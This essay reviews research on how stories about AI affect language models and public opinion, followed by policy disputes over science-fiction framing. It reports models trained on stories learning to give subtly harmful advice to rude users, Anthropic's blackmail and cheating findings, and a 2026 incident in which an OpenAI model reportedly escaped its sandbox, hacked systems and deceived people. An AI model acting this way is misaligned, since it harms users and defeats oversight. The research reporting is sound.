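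AI models may pick up bad behavior even from stories that aren't about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports experiments with short machine-written stories with only human characters. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 stories in which one person helps another with an everyday problem. In 100 of these stories, the person asking for help insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

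The researchers then had another AI play a user who asked the model for advice on new subjects, such as medicine and home safety. The model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users less than 1% of the time. Fewer than 2% of the stories had therefore taught the model to retaliate against rude users, a behavior that tests with only polite users would have missed.

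A model can also pick up a preference that no character states. In another experiment, the helpers always gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration described stiff fingers and other signs that they disliked the work. A model trained on these stories chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone only 16% of the time, compared with 66% for a model trained on stories in which the helpers enjoyed spreadsheets.

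The models mostly copied characters who resembled them. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about half of its conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about a tenth. Whether a character was an AI seemed to matter less, since stories about AIs influenced the model no more than stories about people in preliminary runs.

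If this also holds for ordinary fiction, a chatbot may be unlikely to imitate the Terminator, because the Terminator behaves nothing like a chatbot. It would be more likely to pick up harmful behavior from Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, which gives officials excellent advice and later kills them, or from a courteous human adviser who secretly takes revenge. No experiment has tested these characters.

The stories in these experiments barely have plots, and training concentrated on thousands of them. In normal training, a novel is mixed with an enormous amount of other text. Some of the simple habits persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary conversations, but the effect was much weaker in another test that more closely resembled pretraining.

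### Why the writers of *AI 2027* carried on

Some readers of *AI 2027* told its writers that the scenario might bring about the disaster it warned against, because future AIs would read it. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* answers that later training shapes a model much more than pretraining does. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a film robot. It even seems to share the company's interest in animal rights, which most people who write on the internet do not.

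The group also discusses an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on fake documents claiming that Claude cheats at its tasks. The model cheated more, but further training on how to behave removed most of the effect. The group adds that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean" compared with the thousands of existing stories about good and bad AIs.

The argument that a story is a drop in the ocean of training data is strong for any single book. Tice and colleagues added 1% to a model's pretraining, which took about five billion tokens, or word fragments, far more than any author could write. The argument that later training overrides what a model learned from stories has held up less well. The group made it in 2025, before Tice and colleagues found that the benefits of good examples survived later training and before Anthropic traced the blackmail to a situation that its later training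 had not covered. A model may behave like a well-trained assistant in ordinary chats and still fall back on what it learned from other texts when something unusual happens.

The *AI 2027* team had an obvious interest in concluding that their work was harmless, but they also said that if they were wrong, AI companies should filter their training text or add a million stories about AIs that cooperate with people. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that one organization received $5,000 to explore an "AI fiction publishing house" for this purpose. Language models could write the stories instead of novelists, since Tice and colleagues used them to generate nearly 15 million documents for their experiments.

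## What surveys, interviews and experiments show about the public

Tice and colleagues tested how writing about AI affects a language model by training one without it. Researchers who study the public can't raise people without films, so their evidence is weaker. Most have asked people once what they watch and what they think, which shows what opinions people hold but not where those opinions came from. A few have come closer to identifying causes by questioning the same people twice or randomly assigning who saw a film. In Budapest, two researchers let students talk for up to an hour and noted when films came up.

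### Which stories people had heard

Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 members of a British online panel about the eight hopes and fears in Cave and Dihal's framework, and weighted the answers to match the national population. The 85% who had heard of AI marked which of the eight they had come across in the media or in conversation. They then rated each one from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and rated how likely each was to come true on a similar scale. The table counts ratings of 1 to 3 as concerned, and 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

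| Hope or fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

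Alienation worried as many people as obsolescence did, although far fewer had heard of it. This suggests that people don't become afraid mainly by hearing frightening stories, since the best-known fears should then worry them most. Cave and colleagues admit that their wording for alienation and obsolescence overlapped, since both mentioned relationships with machines. The wording for inhumanity did not have this problem, and inhumanity worried 38% of people although only 13% had heard of it.

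Familiarity matches expectation much better. The four best-known ideas are also the four that most people thought likely. Hearing something often may make it seem probable, but people also hear most about things that are already happening, such as automation and smarter weapons. One survey can't separate these explanations, and nobody asked respondents whether they had heard of an idea from a film, a newspaper or a friend.

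The 30% who thought an uprising likely did not necessarily expect a war like the one in *The Terminator*. They were responding only to the statement that AI might let computers "become more powerful than us", and someone could agree with that while thinking of chess or share trading.

When 622 people described AI in their own words, 156 mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of those 14 named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because of its title, and two named *The Terminator*. About 8% expressed anxiety without being asked about their feelings, often in a single word such as "scary" or "creepy".

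### People who think screen AI is realistic

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 people in the United States in the spring of 2020. Of these, 560 named entertainment as a source of information about AI, and 572 named the news. People who learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think that it could take over the world. They were more likely to think that it could replace workers or spy on people, but so were people who learned about it from the news.

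Opinions differed more between people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically and people who did not. The percentages below come from counts Nader and colleagues published. The rows on affection and optimism exclude people who took no side.

| Opinion about real AI | Thought screen AI realistic | Thought it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| "I could feel affection for an AI" | 42% | 15% |
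| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

People who trusted what they saw on screen were therefore more open to the ideas of love affairs with AI and AI takeover, both common film plots, and they were also more optimistic. They were less likely to mention jobs and surveillance, which Nader and colleagues suggest are covered more in the news than in films. The difference on takeover is the least certain. Nader and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but chance could easily produce a five-point gap between groups of 455 and 175 people.

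The researchers suspect that people learn about AI from the portrayals they find believable. People's existing expectations could also affect which portrayals they find believable, since someone who already expects to grow fond of a machine will probably find *Her* realistic. More than half of viewers called *Her* and the television series *Black Mirror* realistic, but only 35% said so of the *Terminator* films.

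### Science fiction fans who want more AI

In a national survey conducted in March 2020 and announced by the University of Delaware that August, 67% of Americans who often watched science fiction wanted more to be done to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who did not watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society. If films about murderous machines taught viewers to fear AI, the gap should have gone in the other direction. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, called the result "particularly fascinating" because science fiction films so often portray AI negatively.

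It does not follow that the films made anyone keener on AI. People choose what they watch, and this *self-selection* could produce the whole gap. Suppose that films change nobody's mind, and that 80% of people who love new gadgets support developing AI, compared with 40% of everyone else. If two-thirds of frequent viewers love gadgets, support among frequent viewers is

(2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 40%) ≈ 67%.

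If only three-eighths of non-viewers love gadgets, support among them is

(3/8 × 80%) + (5/8 × 40%) = 55%.

This made-up population produces the published figures even though films have no effect in it. Self-selection could just as easily hide a real effect. Films might have frightened the gadget lovers a little and still left them keener on AI than their neighbors.

A fuller analysis supports self-selection. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) analysed responses from all 1,936 people in the March survey. They measured support for AI on a five-point scale, using questions about developing it, publicly funding research on it, and banning it. They found no significant link between watching science fiction and supporting AI after controlling for more than a dozen other differences between people, including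 education, sex, religion, interest in technology news and deference to scientists.

They also re-interviewed 1,205 of the same people about six months later, which is a stronger design because it compares people with their own earlier answers. Frequent viewers' support had not changed significantly more or less than other people's. A small effect is still possible, but if six months of near-daily viewing had lowered support by much more than a tenth of a point, the survey would probably have detected it. But like Young and Carpenter's survey, it could not detect an effect that such films had on nearly everyone long before the first interview.

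The March survey also asked people what first came to mind about AI. Science fiction came up in 11% of answers, and some kind of danger in 13%. Only 56 people, about 3%, wrote about AI taking over or ending the world. People who mentioned a danger were less supportive of AI than others, but those who mentioned a film were not, even though many named menacing machines such as Skynet or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This finding fits the account of fiction as shorthand.

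Brewer and colleagues did find that the link between watching science fiction and opinions of AI may depend on whether viewers follow technology news and talk about technology. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans ended the six months more than half a point more favorable to AI than non-viewers. But fans who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues ended up almost a point less favorable than fans who never did. The researchers suggest that technology news reassures fans because it is mostly positive, while people are more likely to talk about science fiction's menacing robots. The researchers did not observe these conversations, and the combinations of viewing with news or conversation explained less than 1% of the variation in people's opinions, so the idea needs another test.

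Some surveys do find a link between viewing and attitudes to AI. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of the research, describes a 2015 US survey of 1,541 people by Liang and Lee. Participants who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after the researchers allowed for demographic differences. Young and Carpenter's keenest viewers were also more opposed to autonomous weapons. Liang and Lee measured fear, whereas Brewer and colleagues measured support, and a person can be afraid of AI and still want public money spent on studying it.

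### What a picture of the Terminator does

Experiments avoid self-selection by randomly assigning what each participant sees. Pintér found few experiments on science fiction and AI published up to 2025, and some of those lack a comparison. In one, 128 engineering students watched films and read an article about people and robots, and about half of them then considered a technological takeover realistic. Pintér points out that the study does not show what the students thought beforehand, so it is impossible to tell whether the films changed their views.

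The experiment in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) had a proper comparison and a large sample. It was part of the March 2020 survey, in which every participant read a short definition of AI before giving an opinion. One group also read the hopeful claim that AI could make people safer and solve many problems. A second group read the alarming claim that AI "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both claims, and a fourth read neither.

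People were also randomly assigned to see one of three sets of pictures with the text, or none. The sets showed voice assistants (an Amazon speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri), two friendly-looking real robots built by companies, or film villains (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and the Marvel films' robot Ultron). The four kinds of text and four picture conditions made 16 combinations, with about 120 people in each.

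On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the alarming one. The difference was small but statistically significant. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra sentence (2.50). The pictures made no significant difference by themselves, and people who saw the Terminator were about as supportive as people who saw an Amazon speaker.

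The pictures mattered in combination with the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read the alarming sentence and saw the film villains, and highest (2.70) among those who read the hopeful sentence and saw the voice assistants. Even the least supportive group was slightly above the midpoint.

Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who know little about AI rely on the accompanying text to work out what a picture means. If so, a newspaper that prints a metal skeleton above a calm article about military drones may do little harm, but the same picture could make an alarming article more alarming. The participants only glanced at still pictures and answered moments later, so the experiment is too weak to support Pintér's conclusion that science fiction films could fundamentally affect whether the public accepts AI. If the effect depends on long exposure, one more picture of a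 Terminator would add little anyway.

### Two weeks after a robot film

In another experiment, reported in *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two little-known films from 2012 in full. In *Robot and Frank*, an aging jewel thief with a failing memory makes friends with the robot that looks after him. The comparison film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is not about robots and follows journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. After the researchers excluded students who already knew one of the films or missed the second survey, 56 remained, with an average age of 21.

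The students answered questions just after the film and again about 16 days later. Some questions were about whether they had a clear idea of what robots could do for elderly people, such as which chores a robot could take over. Others were about whether they would use such a robot themselves or for their relatives.

Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of care robots, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was nearly identical two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use one, either right after the film or later. This second result is less certain because the sample was small. The true effect on willingness could have been anything from a drop of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds.

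Appel and colleagues give more weight to an indirect effect of the film. The film gave students a clearer idea of care robots, students with a clearer idea felt that such robots fitted their principles better, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. But the study randomized only which film each student saw, so the later steps are correlations between questionnaire answers, with the same weaknesses as any survey. The researchers also suggest that a clearer idea of a robot could put some people off, which might explain why the film did not raise willingness overall.

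The experiment also provides evidence against the absorption account, though it is weak because there were so few students. They found both films equally absorbing. The account predicts that those who were more absorbed by *Robot and Frank* would respond to it more strongly, but they did not. As another reason for doubt, Appel and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which readers relied less on information from a fantasy story than from a story with an everyday setting. People may separate a film set in the far future from their ideas about real life more than they would the realistic story that Green and Brock's participants read.

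*Robot and Frank* is a gentle film about a helpful machine, and a film about a disaster might have lowered willingness. Neither experiment tested this, because Bingaman and colleagues used only still pictures and Appel and colleagues chose a friendly robot. The film changed how well students could picture a robot in the home, which is close to what Vicsek and Pinter call imagination.

### Sixty students in Budapest

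Vicsek and Pinter designed their interviews to separate what people imagine from what they expect. They spoke to 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or engineering or worked in information technology. They interviewed half between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

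The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, whether or not either was likely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen.

Students brought up science fiction without prompting in 50 of the 60 interviews. Eight students said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. About a third of all the students used a title in place of a description. Asked about the distant future, one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Some had never watched the films they mentioned. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said, and another knew about AI takeovers only from other people and jokes on the internet.

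This rate is far higher than in the surveys, where fiction appeared in 2% of the British descriptions of AI and 11% of the American first thoughts. The studies asked different questions in different countries, but the length of the answers probably explains much of the gap. Survey respondents typed a few words, while the students had 30 minutes to an hour. People seem to turn to films more when they have to imagine the future in detail than when they have to define AI.

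The students described bad futures easily and in detail. One student described a world in flames where people run from robots, lose a civil war against them and live on in smaller communities under a machine dictatorship. He thought this came from a film but couldn't remember which. Another feared that people would sit at home all day with nothing useful to do, as in *WALL-E*.

The students' descriptions of good futures were shorter and more domestic. They hoped for better health care and for robots that would cook, clean and wash the dishes. Several described a house that obeys spoken commands, a technology that was already on sale. Only a few students in all the interviews named a film as a model for a good future, and they chose *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. Some borrowed from the pleasant opening scenes of other films, before things go wrong in the plot.

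Most students did not expect the films to come true. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The most common view was that the films contain some truth but are, in one student's words, "terribly amplified". Students who took a machine uprising at all seriously tended to place it one or two centuries away, but they thought helpful household robots quite achievable. A few found the films so negative that they became more hopeful about AI in reaction.

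### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter use the term *AI futures imagination gap* for this unevenness, in which people can picture a bad future with AI much more easily, and in more detail, than a good one. Many of these students still thought the good future was more likely. A survey limited to what they thought was likely would have missed the role films played in their thinking, and counting their mentions of *The Terminator* would have made them seem much more frightened than they were.

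Vicsek and Pinter attribute this to a shortage of narrative templates. Science fiction has plenty of plots about disaster and hardly any about a good society with AI. More than half the students said the bad future was easier to imagine, and they usually cited the number of stories about it. One added that a future where everyone is satisfied leaves little room for drama.

The interviews can't rule out a simpler explanation. Bad futures may be easier to describe on any subject, because a disaster, unlike most of a good life, is an event. Students might be just as vague about a good future for farming or medicine, even if films had no influence on them. Vicsek and Pinter did not ask about another subject for comparison or include a group of people who knew the hopeful stories well. If missing templates are the cause, readers of Banks's Culture novels should be able to describe a good future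 with AI about as easily as a bad one, which would be simple to check.

The two sets of interviews suggest that people draw on other material besides templates. In 2021 and 2022, students had at most tried assistants such as Siri, which several did not consider real AI, and they often relied mainly on science fiction. By the second round, many students had used ChatGPT or image generators. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. The earlier students had often assumed that a machine could never be truly creative, but this belief had largely disappeared by 2024.

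This agrees with Daniel and Musgrave's idea that fiction matters most where people have little real experience. But using chatbots led some students to decide that the films had exaggerated, while others found the films more plausible because a machine could already write so fluently. Vicsek and Pinter also interviewed different people each time, and news about AI had multiplied between the rounds, so using chatbots may not fully explain the change.

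The sample was small, the students were young, educated and living in a capital city, and Vicsek and Pinter warn that the numbers can't be generalized even to Hungarians. Hungarian popular culture relies heavily on Hollywood, and no student mentioned a local work. People who grew up with Astro Boy might have more to say about a good future. Some students may also have exaggerated their optimism. A few said the good future was easier to imagine because they wanted it to happen, and Vicsek and Pinter suspect this was partly wishful thinking.

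### When a real incident replaced the warnings

In the summer of 2026, a real event seems to have changed what some Americans considered plausible. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the firm held on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened to messages about AI and turned a dial to show their reactions from moment to moment.

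The main message started with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to future catastrophes, and ended by calling for regulation. In July, the case for worrying about catastrophe rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models online. As Engagious describes it, an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people stopped dismissing the future dangers as fearmongering.

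The participants then named films and series, including *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, particular episodes of *Star Trek*, and *Maximum Overdrive*, in which trucks and other machines attack people. Unlike the students in Budapest, they had been given a cue, because the August script acknowledged that the dangers sounded like "science fiction" and "Hollywood". Engagious thinks this may be why the titles came up.

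These results warrant caution. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds. For example, it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanizing, which participants received much better. The firm was also doing campaign research, looking for a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", though it names no client. Participants in July had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the incident may have made disaster more believable without changing support for the policies much.

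Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which promised rapid improvements in health, longevity, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of these claims, whereas the students in Budapest had trouble picturing a good future. If such disbelief is common, more detailed pictures of a good future may help people imagine it without making them expect it. But Engagious wrote this script to represent the opposing side, and a better one might have convinced more people.

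The incident may have persuaded people in August because it was real, or simply because it was a vivid story. Green and Brock found that labeling a story as fiction generally doesn't weaken it, which would favor the second explanation. Engagious can't settle the question with its groups because it compared a real story with the opinions of three executives. It would have had to tell some participants that the same events were the plot of a film.

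## The dispute over whether fiction distorts AI policy, and what stories to tell instead

Politicians and executives in 2026, like the Engagious script, compared the dangers of AI to science fiction, some to argue for AI laws and others to argue against them. Critics of the genre complain that it frightens legislators into bad laws, distracts people from harm that AI already does, and makes real dangers easy to dismiss as silly. The first and third complaints are in tension, because a story that makes a danger look silly is unlikely to frighten the same person into banning it.

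### Whether films frighten legislators into bad laws

For decades, films and television series have shown computers that rebel and kill people. If this has taught audiences to see AI as a menace, they may support measures they would otherwise find extreme, such as a pause in development or a federal agency that licenses advanced models. A pause may be hard to end because of *status quo bias*, people's tendency to prefer existing arrangements. Licensing could stifle new ideas and make a country's companies less competitive. On this view, legislators should correct for the influence of fiction before deciding anything.

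Surveys and experiments offer little evidence that films make people oppose AI. Legislators might still react differently from the public, so how they used the stories they cited is also relevant.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill without reading the clause. She later promised to vote against the bill if the clause survived, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). She argued that taking people's land "to link the future Skynet is not very Republican". The Senate removed the clause 99 to 1, and Greene wrote that "humans are safe for now", as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025)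 reports.

Greene's argument depended little on Skynet. Her main reasons were states' rights and jobs in her manufacturing district, and a legislator who had never heard of *The Terminator* could have given both. The other Republican rebels raised concerns about jobs, states' rights and deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people). Greene used the film as shorthand, and it probably had no effect on the vote.

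Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has relied more on fiction. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, an essay from his Senate office, he recalls the scene in *2001* in which HAL "rebels against its human masters". He then adds that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people. In a Senate speech, *Artificial Intelligence*, Sanders warned that "what was once seen as science fiction could soon become a reality". The Independent reported that he also called the fear of AI running the world "not quite so outrageous a concept".

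In September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would impose a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause on the most advanced AI, and prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

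This bill is the best place to look for evidence that fiction has produced bad law. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which could describe Colossus. But the definition also covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

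That is a serious objection, since a system can match people at many tasks without endangering anyone. But the problem lies in the phrase about performance, not in the part that sounds like a film. The phrase resembles how AI companies describe their own goal. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

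The worry about status quo bias applies to the pause, which would last until a new federal department had rules and a way of reviewing models, so any delay in setting up the department would extend the pause. But the same bias would have protected the clause that Greene opposed, which would have kept states from acting until 2035. The bias also favors a company that has already released a model to millions of people, because withdrawing the model then looks like the drastic step.

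A fear of AI that a politician got from a film could still be correct. A new version of *Why They Disagree* compares what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI risk. On extinction, the guests differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about what AI can do now, and both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, and knowing which films they have seen would not settle either question.

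### Whether stories about uprisings hide present harms

*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports online interviews, held in the summer of 2020, with 25 scholars who study AI and its future. The scholars thought that popular stories swing between terrible threats and miracle cures, and they blamed the media, science fiction writers and technology companies. The film the scholars mentioned most was *The Terminator*, followed by *2001*. One scholar called this a "story crisis", but Chubb and colleagues question the word "crisis" because a crisis passes and this condition seems chronic.

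The scholars wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI, such as caring for old people or watering a lawn, and about people whom biased systems treat unfairly. One scholar with very poor eyesight was eagerly waiting for self-driving cars, but their partner hated the idea. Another proposed testing any story about AI by replacing "AI" with "software" and seeing whether it still makes sense.

Several also complained that films leave out the designers. A scientist pointed out that HAL kills the crew because its instructions ranked the mission above their lives, which is "an error of specification from a software standpoint". Sanders's version, in which HAL rebels against its masters, leaves out this error. A senator who remembered the error might ask companies what goals they give their systems and who checks them.

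Paolo Bory, Simone Natale and Christian Katzenbach make a related distinction in *Strong and Weak AI Narratives* (2024). Their "strong" narratives are about future machines indistinguishable from people, and their "weak" ones are about how existing systems work and what they do. "Strong" and "weak" describe the kind of AI in the story, not how persuasive the story is. Bory and his colleagues want weak narratives at the center of public debate.

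Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what specialists believe about popular stories, not the stories themselves. They did not measure whether the stories distracted anyone. Some of the specialists' confidence also looks misplaced now. One said that human-level AI was "more of a question for science fiction" than something people could realistically expect. Six years later, Reason complained that a ban on superintelligence would cover products already in use.

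In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi directly tested the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from its immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms. Immediate harms concerned participants more than catastrophe in every case.

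The researchers tested headlines rather than films, and they measured worry. Distant dangers could still crowd out present ones in newspapers, which have limited space, and in legislatures, which have limited time. But the politicians who cite films don't fit this pattern well. Sanders, for example, mentioned science fiction in a speech after listing AI's effects on jobs, democracy, emotional well-being, children and war.

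### Whether real dangers sound too much like films

Opponents of regulation have used "science fiction" as an insult, most persistently Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. On a podcast early in 2026, he complained that respected people had spread a "science fiction narrative" that didn't help governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques well respected people* reports that he conceded in the same interview that "a lot of very sensible things are being said" by the pessimists.

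By July he had dropped the concession. He urged policymakers not to act on an imagined future that was "just not true — it's science fiction", and called talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense" (Axios, 2026, *Nvidia CEO to Washington*). In September he put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

President Trump went further, calling it a hoax that AI would destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). He also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). His adviser David Sacks was milder, telling CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

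The marching robots come from films. Supporters of the Sanders bill worry about software that acts outside human control, and that software would not need a robot body. By treating the two as the same thing, Trump could dismiss the robots, which are easier to ridicule, and seem to have addressed the worry about software too.

It is hard to know how many people dismiss a danger *because* it sounds like a film. Nvidia would lose sales if governments slowed AI down, and Trump opposed regulation anyway, so both had other reasons to dismiss it. The campaign against autonomous weapons provides better evidence. Established disarmament groups refused to join at first because they feared people would think of Hollywood. Conservatives in the Engagious groups also doubted warnings of catastrophe until they heard about the Hugging Face incident.

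A real event can get the same treatment if people tell it like a film. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) complains about a "viral, sci-fi rendition" of a hack by OpenAI agents that had escaped during testing. He does not deny that the hack happened, and he calls anxiety about AI rational, but he considers much of that month's conversation absurd and irresponsible. His complaint gives anyone who warns about AI a reason to report such incidents plainly, including what the system did and how people found out.

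In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner defends people who use films to think about AI risk. He was answering the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had divided those worried about AI into people with fixable concerns about bias and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Drezner argues that experts and the public both borrow from fiction because history contains very few cases of a new technology threatening everyone. Ian Hogarth, who co-writes an annual report on AI, compared the race to build AI with risky research on viruses, but also with *Jurassic Park*. Drezner is surprised that people don't draw on fiction more often.

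He explains the habit of comparison well, but that does not make the comparisons accurate. A warning's resemblance to fiction is not evidence against it either. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, but that was no reason to ignore the physicists who warned governments about them in 1939.

### Two models that their makers held back

Companies have faced real decisions that look like the release scene. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a few lines of text with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the full one because it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

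In fiction, an AI's maker usually releases it all at once. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months and could have stopped after any of them, an option Forbin gave up when he sealed Colossus in its mountain. But OpenAI could not undo a stage, because nobody can recall a model once other people have copied it.

The absence of a disaster doesn't show that the delay worked. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. Two computer scientists from Brown University published their own model of the same size in August, before OpenAI had released its full version. No wave of abuse followed that release either, which favors the explanation that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

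Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organizations so they could secure their software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic's delay was more purposeful than OpenAI's because its partners had something to repair, while OpenAI mostly watched what happened between its steps. The danger was also easier for outsiders to assess. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear improvement in finding them.

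Neither case has the surprise and reckoning of a release story. The companies mainly feared that people would misuse the models, as in *Slaughterbots*, not that the models would turn on their makers. Both cases were mostly cautious waiting, which hopeful stories tend to skip, perhaps because it makes poor drama.

### Whether such warnings are advertising

Many people suspected that OpenAI called GPT-2 dangerous to make it sound impressive, and people have suspected the same of every such announcement since. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes several versions of this suspicion. One is that companies are hyping their products, because an AI able to kill everyone must be able to handle office work. Another is that they are distracting people from plagiarism and water use. A third is that they want *regulatory capture*, in which rules meant to protect the public end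 up protecting big companies from competitors.

Huang suspects the last of these. In January he said he did not know whether it was the aim, but in July he told Axios that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), Sacks suggested that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, had taken part in something "orchestrated". Alexander points out that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving.

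Alexander's best evidence is about people who have no AI product to promote. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time, and other researchers have given up well-paid jobs to do the same.

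The timing also counts against the view that these warnings were a marketing plan. Dario Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared a race between companies and hoped they could cooperate. Alexander describes Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, as "constantly insisting that their work was too dangerous to release" in those years. Arguments made inside the company would have done little to impress customers.

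Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. His evidence shows only that the warnings are sincere, and a sincere warning can still attract customers and investors. A company can also choose how widely to publicize it. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, but the next month it set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft promised it $1 billion. The publicity from GPT-2 may have helped attract that investment.

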